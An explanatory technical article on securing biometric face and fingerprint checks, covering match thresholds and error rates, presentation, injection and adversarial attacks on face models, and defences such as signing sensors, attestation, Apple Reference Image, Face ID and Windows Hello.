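# Trusted hardware and signed sensor inputs as a defence for biometric AI systems, and their limits

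## How a biometric check works and where false data can enter

Biometric verification automatically compares a person's face, fingerprint, iris or other trait with an earlier record to decide whether the person is who they claim to be. Banks use it to approve payments, border agencies use it at passport gates, and most phone owners use it to unlock their phones. A trained neural network now usually makes the comparison. The network can be extremely accurate on genuine images and still accept a fraudulent one, because its input is a grid of numbers with nothing to prove where they came from. Much of the security of a biometric system therefore depends on the equipment around the network, from the camera to the server that makes the decision.

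### The path of a selfie

Suppose a bank customer buys a new phone, and the bank's app asks for a selfie before allowing payments from that phone. The bank already holds a template, a numerical reference it computed from a picture taken when the customer opened the account. The verifier, here the bank or its software, decides whether to accept the selfie.

The camera's sensor chip turns light from the customer's face into brightness values. A cable inside the phone carries these values to the main processor, where the driver, the program that operates the camera, receives them. The phone converts the values into ordinary video frames, and the operating system passes the frames to the bank's app. The app picks a few frames and sends them over an encrypted connection to the bank's server.

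The server usually checks a sample for fraud before checking whether it matches. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes remote sessions in which anti-spoofing software runs before face recognition, so that only genuine samples are compared. Such software can include presentation attack detection (PAD, often called liveness detection), which checks that a live person is in front of the sensor, and injection attack detection (IAD), which checks that the data came from the sensor and not from a file or a program.

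*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes the steps of face recognition in order. A detector finds the face and draws a box around it. An alignment step rotates and scales the face so that the eyes, nose and mouth fall in standard positions, and further processing may even out pose or lighting. A feature extractor then converts the image into a list of numbers, and a matcher compares the list with the template. Alignment alone raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a well-known face model, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removed about two thirds of its errors.

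Some systems do all of this on the phone and send the bank only the result. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the rules that the US standards institute NIST writes for government services, recommends local comparison because a central verifier is open to attack on a larger scale. However, the bank then has to trust the phone for every step that led to the result.

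### Scores, thresholds and error rates

The list of numbers that the feature extractor produces is an embedding. It often has 512 entries, and it works like a set of coordinates: training arranges them so that pictures of one person land close together and pictures of different people land far apart. The template is an embedding kept from enrolment. To compare two embeddings a and b, most face systems scale each to length one and compute their cosine similarity, which means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products:

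s = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

The score lies between −1 and 1. With only two coordinates, a template of (0.6, 0.8) and a new embedding of (0.8, 0.6) give 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, a close match. The same template and an embedding of (0.8, −0.6) give 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Other traits need other measures. The tests in *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) used Hamming similarity (the share of bits on which two codes agree) for irises and the matching software's own score for fingerprints.

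Two pictures of the same person never give exactly the same embedding, so the bank must choose a threshold and accept every score at or above it. The threshold determines two error rates. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between pictures of the same person that it wrongly rejects. A higher threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. Developers usually fix a target FMR, find the threshold that meets it on a large set of pictures of different people, and report the FNMR at that threshold. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) calls this combination the operating point.

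*Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) estimates thresholds for several openly available face models. The table gives the paper's figures for one model, with the share of honest users that model would turn away on two standard picture collections, LFW and AgeDB. LFW consists of fairly easy pairs, while AgeDB's pairs often show a person at different ages.

| Target FMR | Threshold | FNMR on LFW | FNMR on AgeDB |
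|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.246 | 0.33% | 4.97% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.301 | 0.40% | 8.17% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.520 | 4.57% | 67.97% |

A selfie that scores 0.42 against the customer's template is enough to approve a payment at a bank that allows one false match in 100,000, but not at a bank that allows only one in a million, even if both use the same model.

The bottom row, like other published figures for very strict thresholds, is less certain than its decimals suggest. Kim and colleagues sampled 4,096 people at a time, with one picture each. That gives about 8.4 million pairs, so a threshold of one in a million depends on only the eight or so most similar pairs. Dai and colleagues point out that a person listed twice under different names produces an "impostor" score near 1, and a few such mistakes could account for part of the jump from 0.301 to 0.520. Other errors make a model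 look more accurate than it is. When Dai and colleagues removed from a test set the people who were probably in a model's training data, its measured FNMR rose 3.6-fold at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 and 13.9-fold at one in a million.

Even so, ordinary accuracy is no longer the weak point of good systems. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* (March 2026) reports results from NIST's ongoing test of face verification. An algorithm that ranked only 112th of more than 350 on border photographs had an FNMR of 1.08% at an FMR of one in a million. Official requirements are much looser. *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation models, lists an FMR of 1 in 2,000 for face checks in the European Union's border Entry/Exit System, and 1 in 10,000 for certification by the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards. Temoshok and colleagues also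 require 1 in 10,000, for each demographic group separately.

All these rates apply to strangers who show their own face without trying to impersonate anyone. Temoshok and colleagues cite the FMR's failure to account for active impersonation as a reason to limit the use of biometrics. Their guidelines recommend keeping a separate measure, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), below 0.07. The IAPAR is the share of presentation attacks in which the whole system accepts the impostor. A system could therefore meet both the FMR and IAPAR limits while accepting a prepared fake almost 700 times as often as a stranger who isn't impersonating anyone.

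### Why a face cannot work like a password

A password protects an account because only its owner knows it, but faces and fingerprints "do not constitute secrets", as Temoshok and colleagues write. Anyone can photograph a face or find one online, people leave fingerprints on what they touch, and a high-resolution camera can capture the pattern of an iris. A customer also cannot change their face after someone has copied it. Some techniques let a bank cancel a compromised template and issue a different one from the same face, but few products offer them.

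So a correct picture of the customer proves very little by itself. The verifier also needs evidence that a real camera has just taken it of the living customer. The security of the check depends on how the sample was obtained, which cannot be reliably determined from the embedding. PAD is meant to supply this evidence, but Temoshok and colleagues note that the verifier needs further trust in the sensor or the processing to know that PAD is working as intended. They also allow biometrics only alongside a physical device that the user possesses.

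### Where each attack enters

Security researchers have mapped the weak points of this path since 2001, when Ratha and colleagues published an early model. The current international standard on presentation attacks marks nine weak points. Five kinds of attack cover most of what can go wrong with the bank's selfie.

| Attack | Where it enters | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation attack | In front of the sensor | The camera is pointing at the live customer |
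| Injection attack | Cable, driver, operating system, app or network | The data came from the camera |
| Altered template | The store of enrolled references | The reference still belongs to the customer |
| Altered model | The server or phone that runs recognition | The model and threshold are the ones the bank approved |
| Forged decision | Between the matcher and the payment system | The "yes" came from the comparison |

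In a presentation attack, the sensor works properly but records a fake, such as a printed photo, a mask or an artificial finger. In an injection attack, other data replaces the camera's before the feature extractor runs. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a working draft from the two main international standards bodies, describes two ways to do this. The attacker can install something that the app treats as a real camera, or leave the real camera in place and swap its data on the way to the recognition system. Both require partial control of the device, which a person using their own phone at home has. The draft rates injection as harder on a phone than on a computer, but still possible.

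Encryption between the app and the server does little to keep out most false data. It stops an outsider from changing frames on the network, but it also protects frames that were already false when the app received them. The ISO/IEC draft says that defences that target the route of injection, rather than examine the injected picture, usually depend on cryptography, and that an app cannot otherwise be sure its data comes from a trusted camera. The draft does not cover how to evaluate secure elements and similar cryptographic mechanisms.

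The remaining attacks don't need a false picture. An attacker who can write to the store of templates can put their own embedding in the customer's record, then take a genuine selfie that passes every check on the camera. Changing the model, lowering the match threshold or using a program to change the matcher's result from "no" to "yes" has a similar effect. What these attacks require depends on where the comparison happens. If it happens on the bank's server, the attacker must break into the bank's systems. If it happens on the phone, the template, the model and the decision are all on a device that may belong to the attacker.

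### Adversarial examples

An attacker who controls the input can also use an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. Kilany and Mahfouz distinguish two aims of such attacks on face verification. In an impersonation attack, someone tries to pass as a particular other person, and in an obfuscation attack, someone tries to avoid being matched with themselves. The changes can be too small for a human to notice. A white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the model, can calculate which changes will move the embedding furthest. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge and has to work out the changes on a different model, hoping they also work on the target. They often do, so keeping a model secret gives only partial protection.

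How easily an attacker can fool a face model depends heavily on how much of the input they control. Several common face models take a picture of 112 by 112 pixels in three colours, or 37,632 numbers. An attacker who can inject data can set each number exactly, while one who has to go through a real camera can alter only the scene, with make-up, glasses or a pattern held near the face, and the lens, lighting and sensor noise then change the result. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives these difficulties as the reason attacks made of fine pixel noise are hard to carry out in the real world. Yet in trials reported in *From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026), patterns shown to a commercial camera made it fail to recognise an enrolled person between 24% and 56% of the time, depending on the method.

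Kim and colleagues tested how well an attacker can impersonate someone when free to submit any image. They submitted computer-generated faces directly to Amazon's commercial face-comparison service, set to the strict threshold that Amazon recommends for law enforcement. On LFW, the service accepted 92.8% of them as the target person, although they did not look much like the target to a human. The strict threshold, which protects against chance resemblance, did not protect against deliberate impersonation. Kim and colleagues propose that services stop returning similarity scores, though this would not stop an insider, and that developers train models differently. One alternative training method cut the success rate to 0.13% on an open model. They did not test the faces in front of a camera, where printing might distort them and PAD might detect them.

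A bank that opens accounts remotely is exposed to this kind of input, and Shapira and colleagues name remote customer checks as a case where the operator does not control the device. Their attack edits features such as age and expression to prevent a match. When they retrained face models on the attack's output, accuracy under attack improved by up to 28.6% compared with undefended models, but the retrained models are still exposed to attacks the training did not cover. It would be safer to stop attackers from freely choosing the pixels, which engineers try to do with cryptography and special hardware.

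### The building blocks of trusted capture

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single pixel in a picture gives a completely different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A hash therefore identifies a picture precisely, but it does not show who made the picture, because anyone can compute it.

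To make digital signatures, a signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer's device hashes the picture and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the picture. A valid signature shows that someone or something with access to the private key signed this exact data, but it doesn't show whether the picture is true. A camera module that holds such a key and signs its own readings is called a signing sensor.

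The bank still has to know that a given public key belongs to a real camera and not to a program on a fraudster's laptop. It checks this using a certificate chain. The camera's maker signs a certificate, a short statement that the key belongs to one of its devices, and a higher authority may sign a certificate for the maker. Trust in all the device keys derives from the root key at the top of the chain. The bank stores the public half of the root key and uses it to check each certificate in the chain. If a device key leaks, the maker can revoke it, or declare it no longer valid, but this only works if the bank consults the current list of revoked keys.

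A signature on last year's selfie stays mathematically valid, so an attacker could record the signed selfie and send it again. The usual remedy is a nonce, a fresh random number that the bank sends at the start of each session. The sensor signs the picture and the nonce together, so the bank can recognise an old recording by its wrong number.

A secure element is a small tamper-resistant chip that stores keys and signs with them without releasing them. It has far too little computing power to run a face model. Larger programs can run in an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE). This is a hardware-isolated area, usually inside a main processor, that other software on the machine, even the operating system, should not be able to read or alter. The best-known families are Intel's SGX, AMD's SEV and Arm's TrustZone, which is common in phones.

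Attestation lets a remote party check what is running in a trusted execution environment, using a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the device and its software. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes the exchange for SGX. If a bank's biometric matcher ran in an SGX enclave, the bank would send a challenge with a nonce. The processor would report a hash of the code loaded into the enclave, and a special enclave with access to a hardware-bound key would sign the report. The bank would then verify the signature, check for revocations, and compare the hash with those of the versions it approves. TrustZone had no built-in remote attestation in 2022, so designers who wanted it had to add it.

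Temoshok and colleagues recommend that verifiers establish the integrity of the sensor and the device around it, and they accept sensor authentication and attestation as ways to do so. Designers disagree about how far to rely on such hardware. Some want the sensor to sign every reading, so that the bank can refuse any picture without a valid signature from a known device. Others want the matcher to run inside protected hardware, so that an attacker who controls the rest of the machine still cannot alter the template, the model or the decision. Still others distrust the device altogether and want the bank to check each picture or video for signs of forgery, regardless of its signature.

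## The case for signing data at the sensor

If a bank requires a valid sensor signature on every selfie, an attacker who could have sent it any file must now put something in front of a real camera.

### What the attacker can no longer choose

If each of the 37,632 numbers in a common face model's input is a whole number from 0 to 255, the count of possible pictures has more than 90,000 digits. Call the picture x, the model f, the customer's template t and the match threshold τ. Without signing, an attacker who controls the phone may submit any x at all, and to pass the matcher they only need one that satisfies

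similarity(f(x), t) ≥ τ

A white-box attacker can adjust the input x step by step until the score passes the threshold. If the attacker also knows the presentation attack detection (PAD) network, they can use the same method to fool both networks at once.

With signing, the bank considers only pictures of the form

x = S(scene, noise)

Here S is what the sensor does to the light that reaches it, and noise is the random variation in every reading. For now, x stands for both the sensor's output and the model's input, although real systems process the picture in between. The attacker can still choose the scene, but not the individual pixels. They need a scene whose picture passes the threshold however the lens, exposure and noise change it. Many altered pictures that fool a model when injected do not correspond to any scene that anyone could build.

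Signing at the sensor also slows trial and error. An attack that needs 10,000 attempts takes under two minutes if a program can submit a hundred files a second. If each attempt requires a ten-second session with a real camera, the same attack takes about 28 hours. If each sensor has its own key, the bank can also count the attempts from one device and block that device.

The rule is stricter than the formula suggests, because the sensor must actually have produced and signed x, not just be capable of producing it. The bank would reject even a deepfake that perfectly reproduced a real camera's noise, because it would lack a signature. The best argument for signing is probably that its protection against injected pictures does not weaken as image generators improve. *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) makes a similar point about news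 photographs. Gregory, who has worked on verifiable cameras with the human-rights group WITNESS, welcomes a check that is "cryptographic, not a probability".

### The protocol and one login

A signed login depends on two steps at the factory and four more each time the customer takes a selfie.

1. The sensor generates a private key and a matching public key. The private key never leaves the chip.
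2. The maker reads out the public key and signs a certificate that links it to a sensor of a certain model.
3. When the customer starts a login, the bank picks a nonce n, records which session it is for, and sends it to the phone. The phone passes it to the sensor.
4. The sensor takes a picture R and signs it together with the nonce and the metadata M, such as the exposure time and the sensor's operating mode. The signature is σ = Sign(R ∥ n ∥ M), where ∥ means joined end to end.
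5. The phone sends R, n, M, σ and the certificate to the bank.
6. The bank runs its checks.

The bank first checks that the certificate chains to a root key it trusts and that the device is not on the revocation list. It then verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate, checks that the nonce matches the one it sent, and confirms from the metadata that the sensor was in an acceptable mode. Only a picture that passes every check goes on to PAD and the matcher.

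The phone's operating system handles all of these messages, but the bank doesn't have to trust it, because malware on the phone can't change the picture, the nonce or the metadata without breaking the signature. The malware can still stop a login from going through.

Suppose the bank sends the nonce 5820 (a real one would be far longer). The table shows how the checks treat a genuine selfie and four attempts at fraud.

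| What the bank receives | Certificate | Signature | Nonce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new selfie from the customer's phone | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A signed selfie recorded at an earlier login | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |
| A new signed selfie with one pixel edited | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| An injected deepfake with a signature copied from a new selfie | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| A picture signed by an unknown device | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |

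The recorded selfie is a genuine picture of the customer with a genuine signature, but it carries an old nonce, say 3174. If the attacker overwrites 3174 with 5820, the signature no longer matches the data, so the attempt fails the signature check instead. The sensor has to sign the picture and the nonce together because, with separate signatures, an attacker could pair an old picture with a new nonce.

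The edited selfie fails because its hash has changed, and the deepfake fails because the copied signature belongs to another picture. In the last row, the attacker's program generates its own key and signs whatever the attacker likes. That signature is mathematically correct, but it fails because no certificate connects the key to the maker's root key.

For routine logins, the bank could also store the public key of the customer's sensor and reject every other sensor, even genuine ones. That doesn't help in the selfie example, where the customer has just bought a new phone and the bank has no key on file for it. The bank would accept any certified sensor, including the one in the attacker's own phone, and the attacker would then need a scene that fools PAD and the matcher.

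### Sensor attestation and sensor seal

Stefan Saroiu and Alec Wolman of Microsoft Research argued for trusted sensors on phones in a 2010 workshop paper. Two years later they worked with He Liu and Himanshu Raj to design a version that app developers could use. *Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors* (2012) addresses the problem that malware on a phone can easily fake a location, a photo or a health reading. It proposes two operations, sensor attestation and sensor seal.

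Sensor attestation returns a reading with a signature that also covers the sensor's settings. The signing key belongs to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers, and the same key signs an attestation of the protected software that took the reading. A verifier can then conclude that "this platform with this specific configuration produced this sensor reading". The settings matter because a correctly signed reading can still mislead. Liu and colleagues point out that some GPS receivers have a simulation mode that reports false locations. Their interface for a trusted camera therefore returns the picture and the signature along with every setting that affects the picture, such as flash mode and white balance.

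Sensor seal encrypts a secret and ties it to a rule about sensor readings. When an app asks for the secret, the system takes a new reading and decrypts the secret only if the reading satisfies the rule. Liu and colleagues built TrustedDrive, which opens a confidential part of a disk only when the trusted GPS places the computer on the employer's premises. A biometric equivalent would seal a login key to the owner's face, so that the phone would release the key only after a new capture matched. The bank would then receive proof that the phone had used the key. It would not receive a picture of the face, so it would have to trust the phone's comparison.

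The prototypes, one for ordinary PC processors and one for Arm's TrustZone, worked only with GPS. Liu and colleagues specified the camera interface but did not build it. In both prototypes, protected software on the main processor signs the readings, so a camera built this way would still rely on an unauthenticated cable between sensor and processor. The design also assumes that the maker installs keys securely and that nobody breaks the protected software or physically attacks the TPM. It does not protect against someone who changes what the sensor measures, as in the paper's example of holding a lighter next to a temperature sensor. The equivalent for a face camera is a presentation attack.

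### The WebAuthn proposal

WebAuthn is a web standard for logging in with a key kept on the user's device. In March 2021 a contributor to its public mailing list, run by the standards body W3C (2021), proposed extending trusted capture to remote face checks. The contributor's team had worked with the chip maker Qualcomm on a demonstration in which camera data went straight into an enclave's memory. Software in the enclave could sign and encrypt the data, but ordinary apps couldn't read or change it. The contributor argued that an attacker who can't send their own file can only show the camera a screen or a print, which AI can detect.

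The argument is that signing deals with injection, while PAD deals with everything in front of the lens. PAD can look for traces that a screen or a sheet of paper may leave in a picture, such as a pixel grid or a flat surface, but an injected video need not contain any. Signing forces the attacker back to methods that PAD was built to catch. However, the comment on the W3C list gives no detection rates, and an attacker can also wear a mask instead of using a screen or print.

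The contributor also said that the website needs proof that the result is authentic if the phone does the comparison, and proof that the data is authentic if the website's server does it. In a weaker version of the second proof, the browser would sign the picture and the operating system would attest that nobody had tampered with the browser. The contributor thought this would be useful against ordinary attackers, but agreed with another participant that resisting stronger ones would mean securing the whole camera stack, which is all the hardware and software that handles the picture.

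### Apple Reference Image

In September 2026 Apple began selling phones with a sensor that signs its own pixels. The feature, Apple Reference Image, is an opt-in photography mode for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. It is not a face-login system, and it uses the camera on the back of the phone, while a bank's selfie check would normally use the front one. In its press release announcing the phones, Apple (2026) presented Face ID, which unlocks the phone and approves purchases, as a separate feature. At launch, users in the European Union could view reference images but not capture them, and the feature was unavailable in China. Some developers also doubted that identity verification was the right use for it, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Even so, the design shows how a manufacturer can carry out most of the protocol in a consumer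 phone.

In a technical post on the design, Apple (2026) rejects signing only the raw sensor values, because that doesn't give anyone a viewable picture. It also rejects waiting to sign the finished photo, because an attacker may already have fed false pixels into the connection from the sensor, or taken over the operating system and altered the picture. Apple directs this second objection at cameras that follow C2PA, an industry standard for recording a picture's origin and edits, and a Nikon camera that used the standard has signed a picture it did not take. In Apple's design, the phone first creates a signed "digital negative" and later turns it into a viewable reference image.

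Each sensor generates its key pair when the factory first initialises it, and Apple certifies the public key. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) identifies the key type as ECDSA P-256, a widely used signature scheme. When the user selects the reference mode, the sensor restarts in a state where its own firmware cannot modify the pixels. It signs them immediately after capture, before the operating system receives them. Anyone who injects data after that point, even on the cable inside the phone, therefore breaks the signature.

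Some of the metadata, such as the focal length and the limits of the digital zoom, comes from outside the sensor. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in the phone, signs these values with a key of its own. Husain and Nguyen write the two signatures in simplified form as

σ_S = Sign_sensor(R ∥ h)

σ_E = Sign_SecureEnclave(H(σ_S) ∥ M)

R is the raw picture, h is a hash of timestamp and device information, H is a hash function and M is the outside metadata. The second signature covers a hash of the first, so moving the zoom values from one photo to another invalidates the second signature.

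Both keys could be genuine and still come from different phones. To rule this out, Apple records the pairing at the factory in a signed device manifest that links the sensor's identity to that of the Secure Enclave. An attestation also covers the Secure Enclave's key. According to Apple's documentation for companies that manage employees' devices, such attestations contain identifiers of the main circuit board, the public key, and hashes of the firmware and operating system that the phone calculated as it started. A verifier can use these to tell what hardware holds the key and what software was running.

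A phone's clock is weak evidence of when a photo was taken, since the owner can change it. Apple instead runs a timestamp service, and the phone regularly requests a signed token from it, on average every 15 minutes worldwide. The most recent token goes into the signed data and shows that the photo is no older than the token. After capture, the phone requests a second timestamp, which sets the latest time the photo could have been taken. The gap between the two timestamps widens when the phone has no network connection. Rechsteiner (2026) reports in *«Apple Reference Image»* that if the earlier timestamp can't be verified, the system substitutes 31 March 2026, a date before the feature existed.

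Such a window is good enough for a news photo, but a login needs a narrower one. Suppose a bank opens a session at 10:00 and receives a picture with bounds of 9:50 and 10:01. The bank can't tell whether the phone took it for this session or eight minutes earlier for some other purpose. The timestamps also come from Apple and don't name a recipient, so a picture a customer took for one company could be sent on to another. A face-login version of the design would need a nonce from the bank, which would solve both problems.

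The negative can stay on the phone indefinitely. If the user wants a viewable reference image, the phone uploads the negative to Private Cloud Compute, a group of Apple servers that process data in protected hardware and attest to the software they run. The servers verify the signatures, the timestamps and the pairing of sensor and Secure Enclave. They then develop the negative by converting the raw data into an ordinary JPEG, and attach a signature from Apple's signing service.

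The servers also run a neural network that scores whether the raw data has the physical characteristics of a real Apple sensor. Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, describes this as a second line of defence and says that Apple keeps its workings private so that attackers can't study it. Even though Apple controls the sensor, the phone and the servers, it still checks the content of a correctly signed picture in case someone has got around the signature.

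The final signature combines RSA-3072, an established scheme, with ML-DSA-87, which is meant to resist quantum computers. The sensor's ECDSA signature has no such protection. That could matter for a negative left undeveloped for decades, but it matters much less for a login, where the signature only has to stay secure for the few seconds until the bank checks it.

**Revocation.** Apple can revoke a single photo or every photo from one sensor. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026), which is based on a privacy notice in a test version of the software, adds that Apple can refuse to authenticate new pictures from a suspect sensor. Apple can therefore withdraw authentication from pictures that had already passed, which revoking a key only for future use would not do.

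Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, and outsiders are not supposed to be able to tell whether two of them came from the same phone. Apple chose this to protect photographers. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it wanted to avoid "an explicit, public credential for photographers". A bank would usually want to tell sensors apart, but with reference images it could not recognise a customer's sensor or keep its own list of blocked sensors, and it would depend on Apple to notice a compromised one.

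### From signed raw data to the model's input

In a raw reading from a colour sensor, each pixel typically records only red, green or blue, depending on the filter in front of it. A step called demosaicing estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, so two thirds of the colour values in the result are estimates. Further steps correct for the lens letting in less light at the corners, adjust the overall tones and compress the file. Face detection and alignment then change the picture again, so few if any of the 37,632 numbers that reach the model are ones the sensor signed.

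So the formula x = S(scene, noise) leaves out a step. The sensor signs R, but the model receives

x = P(R)

where P stands for all the processing. If the phone sends the bank only x, the sensor's signature is useless, because the hash of x has no relation to the hash of R. Sending both isn't enough either, unless the bank can check that one came from the other. An attacker could take a genuine signed picture of an empty wall and submit it along with a deepfake. Liu and colleagues met the same problem in 2012 with an ordinary photo: when a user crops it before uploading it, the signature fails, just as it would after malicious editing.

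The bank could ask for R and do all the processing itself. A 12-megapixel sensor that records 10 bits per pixel produces 15 megabytes per frame, which is acceptable for one selfie, but a liveness-check video at 30 frames a second would produce 450 megabytes per second. The bank would also have to test its models again, because they were trained on pictures that phones had processed in their own ways. Rechsteiner expects reference images to look duller than normal iPhone photos because they receive only basic processing, and a face model may not perform equally well on both.

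Another solution is to have a protected program process the data and certify the result. Liu and colleagues outline a version in which a program on the device verifies the sensor's signature, crops or shrinks the picture, and uploads it, while the hardware prevents other software from changing the program. Apple does something similar on its servers. In both cases the verifier has to trust the program as well as the sensor, and attestation is the main evidence about the program.

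Husain and Nguyen tested how far that evidence can be trusted. They built two small servers that imitated the relevant parts of Private Cloud Compute. Both resized and re-encoded photos using software from an approved public list, but one also secretly performed a training step on each photo and kept part of the result. Across 27 photos, both servers passed every attestation check and returned identical files. The client rejected the training server when the researchers took its software off the list, which showed that the checks were working.

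What the second server kept was a gradient, the list of adjustments that a training step would make to a neural network. In the type of network they used, the gradient for the weights W of a neuron equals the gradient for its bias b (a constant that the neuron adds) multiplied by the input. The researchers could therefore recover the input by division:

input = (gradient for W) / (gradient for b)

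This recovered a 64-by-64-pixel version of every photo, almost without error, from about 48 kilobytes of data. In a face check, a copy that size could be useful to a thief. The test shows that attestation identifies a program without proving how the program behaves. It doesn't show that Apple keeps anything, as the researchers acknowledge. They wrote and approved both programs themselves, on their own machines.

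The returned pictures were correct in this experiment, so the failure affected only privacy. The same reasoning should apply to authenticity, although Husain and Nguyen did not test it. If an approved program had a flaw that let someone swap the face during processing, the attestation would still be valid. The bank's confidence therefore depends on whether someone competent has examined the code. Apple publishes the software of Private Cloud Compute for this purpose, but Husain and Nguyen cite earlier research that found outsiders can't confirm that the published source code produces the programs Apple runs. Apple may also publish some of those programs up to 90 days late.

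Husain and Nguyen discuss several ways to reduce this dependence. If the processing were open and gave exactly the same result every time, anyone with the negative could repeat it and compare the results. However, corrections specific to one maker's hardware are hard to standardise. Several independent parties could each process the picture and compare results, but all of them would see it. A zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the data behind it, could in principle let the phone prove to the bank that x came from a validly signed R without sending R. This would fit the bank's problem best, but such proofs still take a lot of computation for image processing and neural networks.

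The phone could also do all the processing itself, so the raw picture would never have to leave it. But the processing would have to remain trustworthy even if an attacker had taken over the operating system. That requires protected hardware powerful enough to handle full pictures, and a phone with such hardware might be able to run the face model on it too.

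## The case for running the matcher inside protected hardware

A phone that runs the face model in protected hardware doesn't have to send the bank a picture. It can compare the selfie with a template stored on the phone and, if they match, sign the bank's nonce with a private key and send back the signature. The phone also doesn't have to prove to the bank how the raw picture became the model's input, because that processing happens in the protected hardware too.

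The design must keep the sensor's data, the template, the model and the decision inside one boundary that the phone's operating system cannot cross. An attacker who can change any of them may get a match without the customer being present. With this design, a thief who breaks into the bank finds only public keys. NIST also prefers local comparison because it avoids creating large central targets.

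### A key instead of a face

Suppose the customer has already proved their identity to the bank on this phone. The bank's app has the protected processor create a key pair, and the bank stores the public key. At each later login, the bank sends a nonce, the customer looks at the phone, and the protected processor signs the nonce only if the face matches. Passkeys, the login keys of the WebAuthn standard, usually work roughly this way.

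An app could instead ask the phone whether the face check succeeded. Apple's *Uses for Optic ID, Face ID, and Touch ID* explains that apps learn only this result and never see the biometric data. If the bank relies on the result alone, an attacker who controls the app can report a failed check as a success. Requiring a signature prevents this because the app doesn't hold the key needed to produce one.

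However, the signature shows only that someone matched a template enrolled on this phone, and the phone has no record of whose face the bank has on file. The bank therefore needs another check, perhaps a remote selfie, before it can register a key for a newly bought phone.

The bank also depends on the phone's rules for enrolment. On Apple devices, adding a fingerprint requires the passcode, so a thief who has seen the owner type it can add their own fingerprint. An app can guard against this by tying its key to the faces or fingerprints enrolled at the time, so that a new enrolment makes the key unusable.

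### Face ID and Touch ID

Apple makes the sensor, the processor and the operating system, so it can pair the parts at the factory. Apple's *Biometric security* describes a strict separation between the sensor, which captures the biometric, and the Secure Enclave, which stores the template and compares the captured biometric with it.

1. The camera system finds a face and checks that the eyes are open and directed at the device.
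2. It projects thousands of infrared dots and captures a series of flat infrared images and depth maps. It randomises the order of these captures and also projects a pattern specific to the device.
3. It signs the series and sends it to the Secure Enclave.
4. A protected part of the phone's neural processor converts the series into a numerical representation and compares it with the template.
5. If they match, the Secure Enclave releases a key.

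Apple says the random order and the device-specific pattern defend against both digital and physical fakes. They work partly like a nonce, since a recording from an earlier unlock or another phone would probably have the wrong order or pattern. Apple's *Facial matching security* also describes a separate neural network that checks for photos and masks.

Touch ID protects its link differently, by encrypting fingerprint data between the sensor and the Secure Enclave. The data passes through the main processor, which forwards it but cannot read it. At the factory, Apple gives each sensor and its Secure Enclave a shared secret key, different for every pair. The two use it to agree on a fresh session key, which they use to encrypt the data and detect any change to it. A shared secret is enough because only one chip has to check the data. If many different banks had to check it, the data would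 need a public-key signature.

Apple's key release works by encryption. With Face ID off, the Secure Enclave discards the keys to the best-protected files whenever the phone locks, and only the passcode can restore them. With Face ID on, it keeps these keys but encrypts them with another key, which it passes to the biometric subsystem. The subsystem releases that key after a successful match. A restart erases the key, so the phone requires the passcode before Face ID can unlock it again.

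Apple encrypts the templates so that only the Secure Enclave can use them, and they never leave the device, even in a backup. Still, the templates can change without anyone breaking the hardware. If a face narrowly fails to match and the user immediately enters the passcode, Face ID takes another capture and adds it to the stored data. This helps an owner who has grown a beard, but a relative who looks similar and knows the passcode might gradually get the phone to accept their face too. Face ID limits the risk by discarding these additions after a certain number of matches, or if the user stops matching them.

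### Windows sensors and Enhanced Sign-in Security

Microsoft has to make a similar design work on computers, cameras and fingerprint readers from many manufacturers. Its biometric login, Windows Hello, unlocks a private key that the computer normally keeps in its TPM security chip. Microsoft's *Sensor requirements for secure biometrics*, written for Windows 10, describes a protocol in which the sensor must directly provide the TPM with the proof needed to unlock the key.

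When Windows first encounters a secure sensor, it sets up a secret k that the sensor shares with the TPM. At each login, Windows gets a nonce n from the TPM and passes it to the sensor. The sensor compares the finger or face inside its own protected environment. If it recognises user u, it returns

a = HMAC(k, n ∥ u)

An HMAC is a short code computed from a message and a secret key, and nobody without the key can feasibly produce it. The TPM checks the code before allowing use of that user's login key. Malware in Windows can read the code in transit, but the code expires within seconds and the malware can't change which user it identifies. Microsoft also requires these sensors to keep the samples away from the normal operating system and to have PAD.

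The protocol is probably most vulnerable during the first pairing. Microsoft promises that the secret is "never again exposed to the OS", which suggests that malware already on the computer then could learn it. Enhanced Sign-in Security (ESS), a stricter mode described in Microsoft's *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security*, addresses this by requiring fingerprint sensors to carry a Microsoft-issued certificate from the factory. Protected software checks the certificate before opening a secure session with the sensor.

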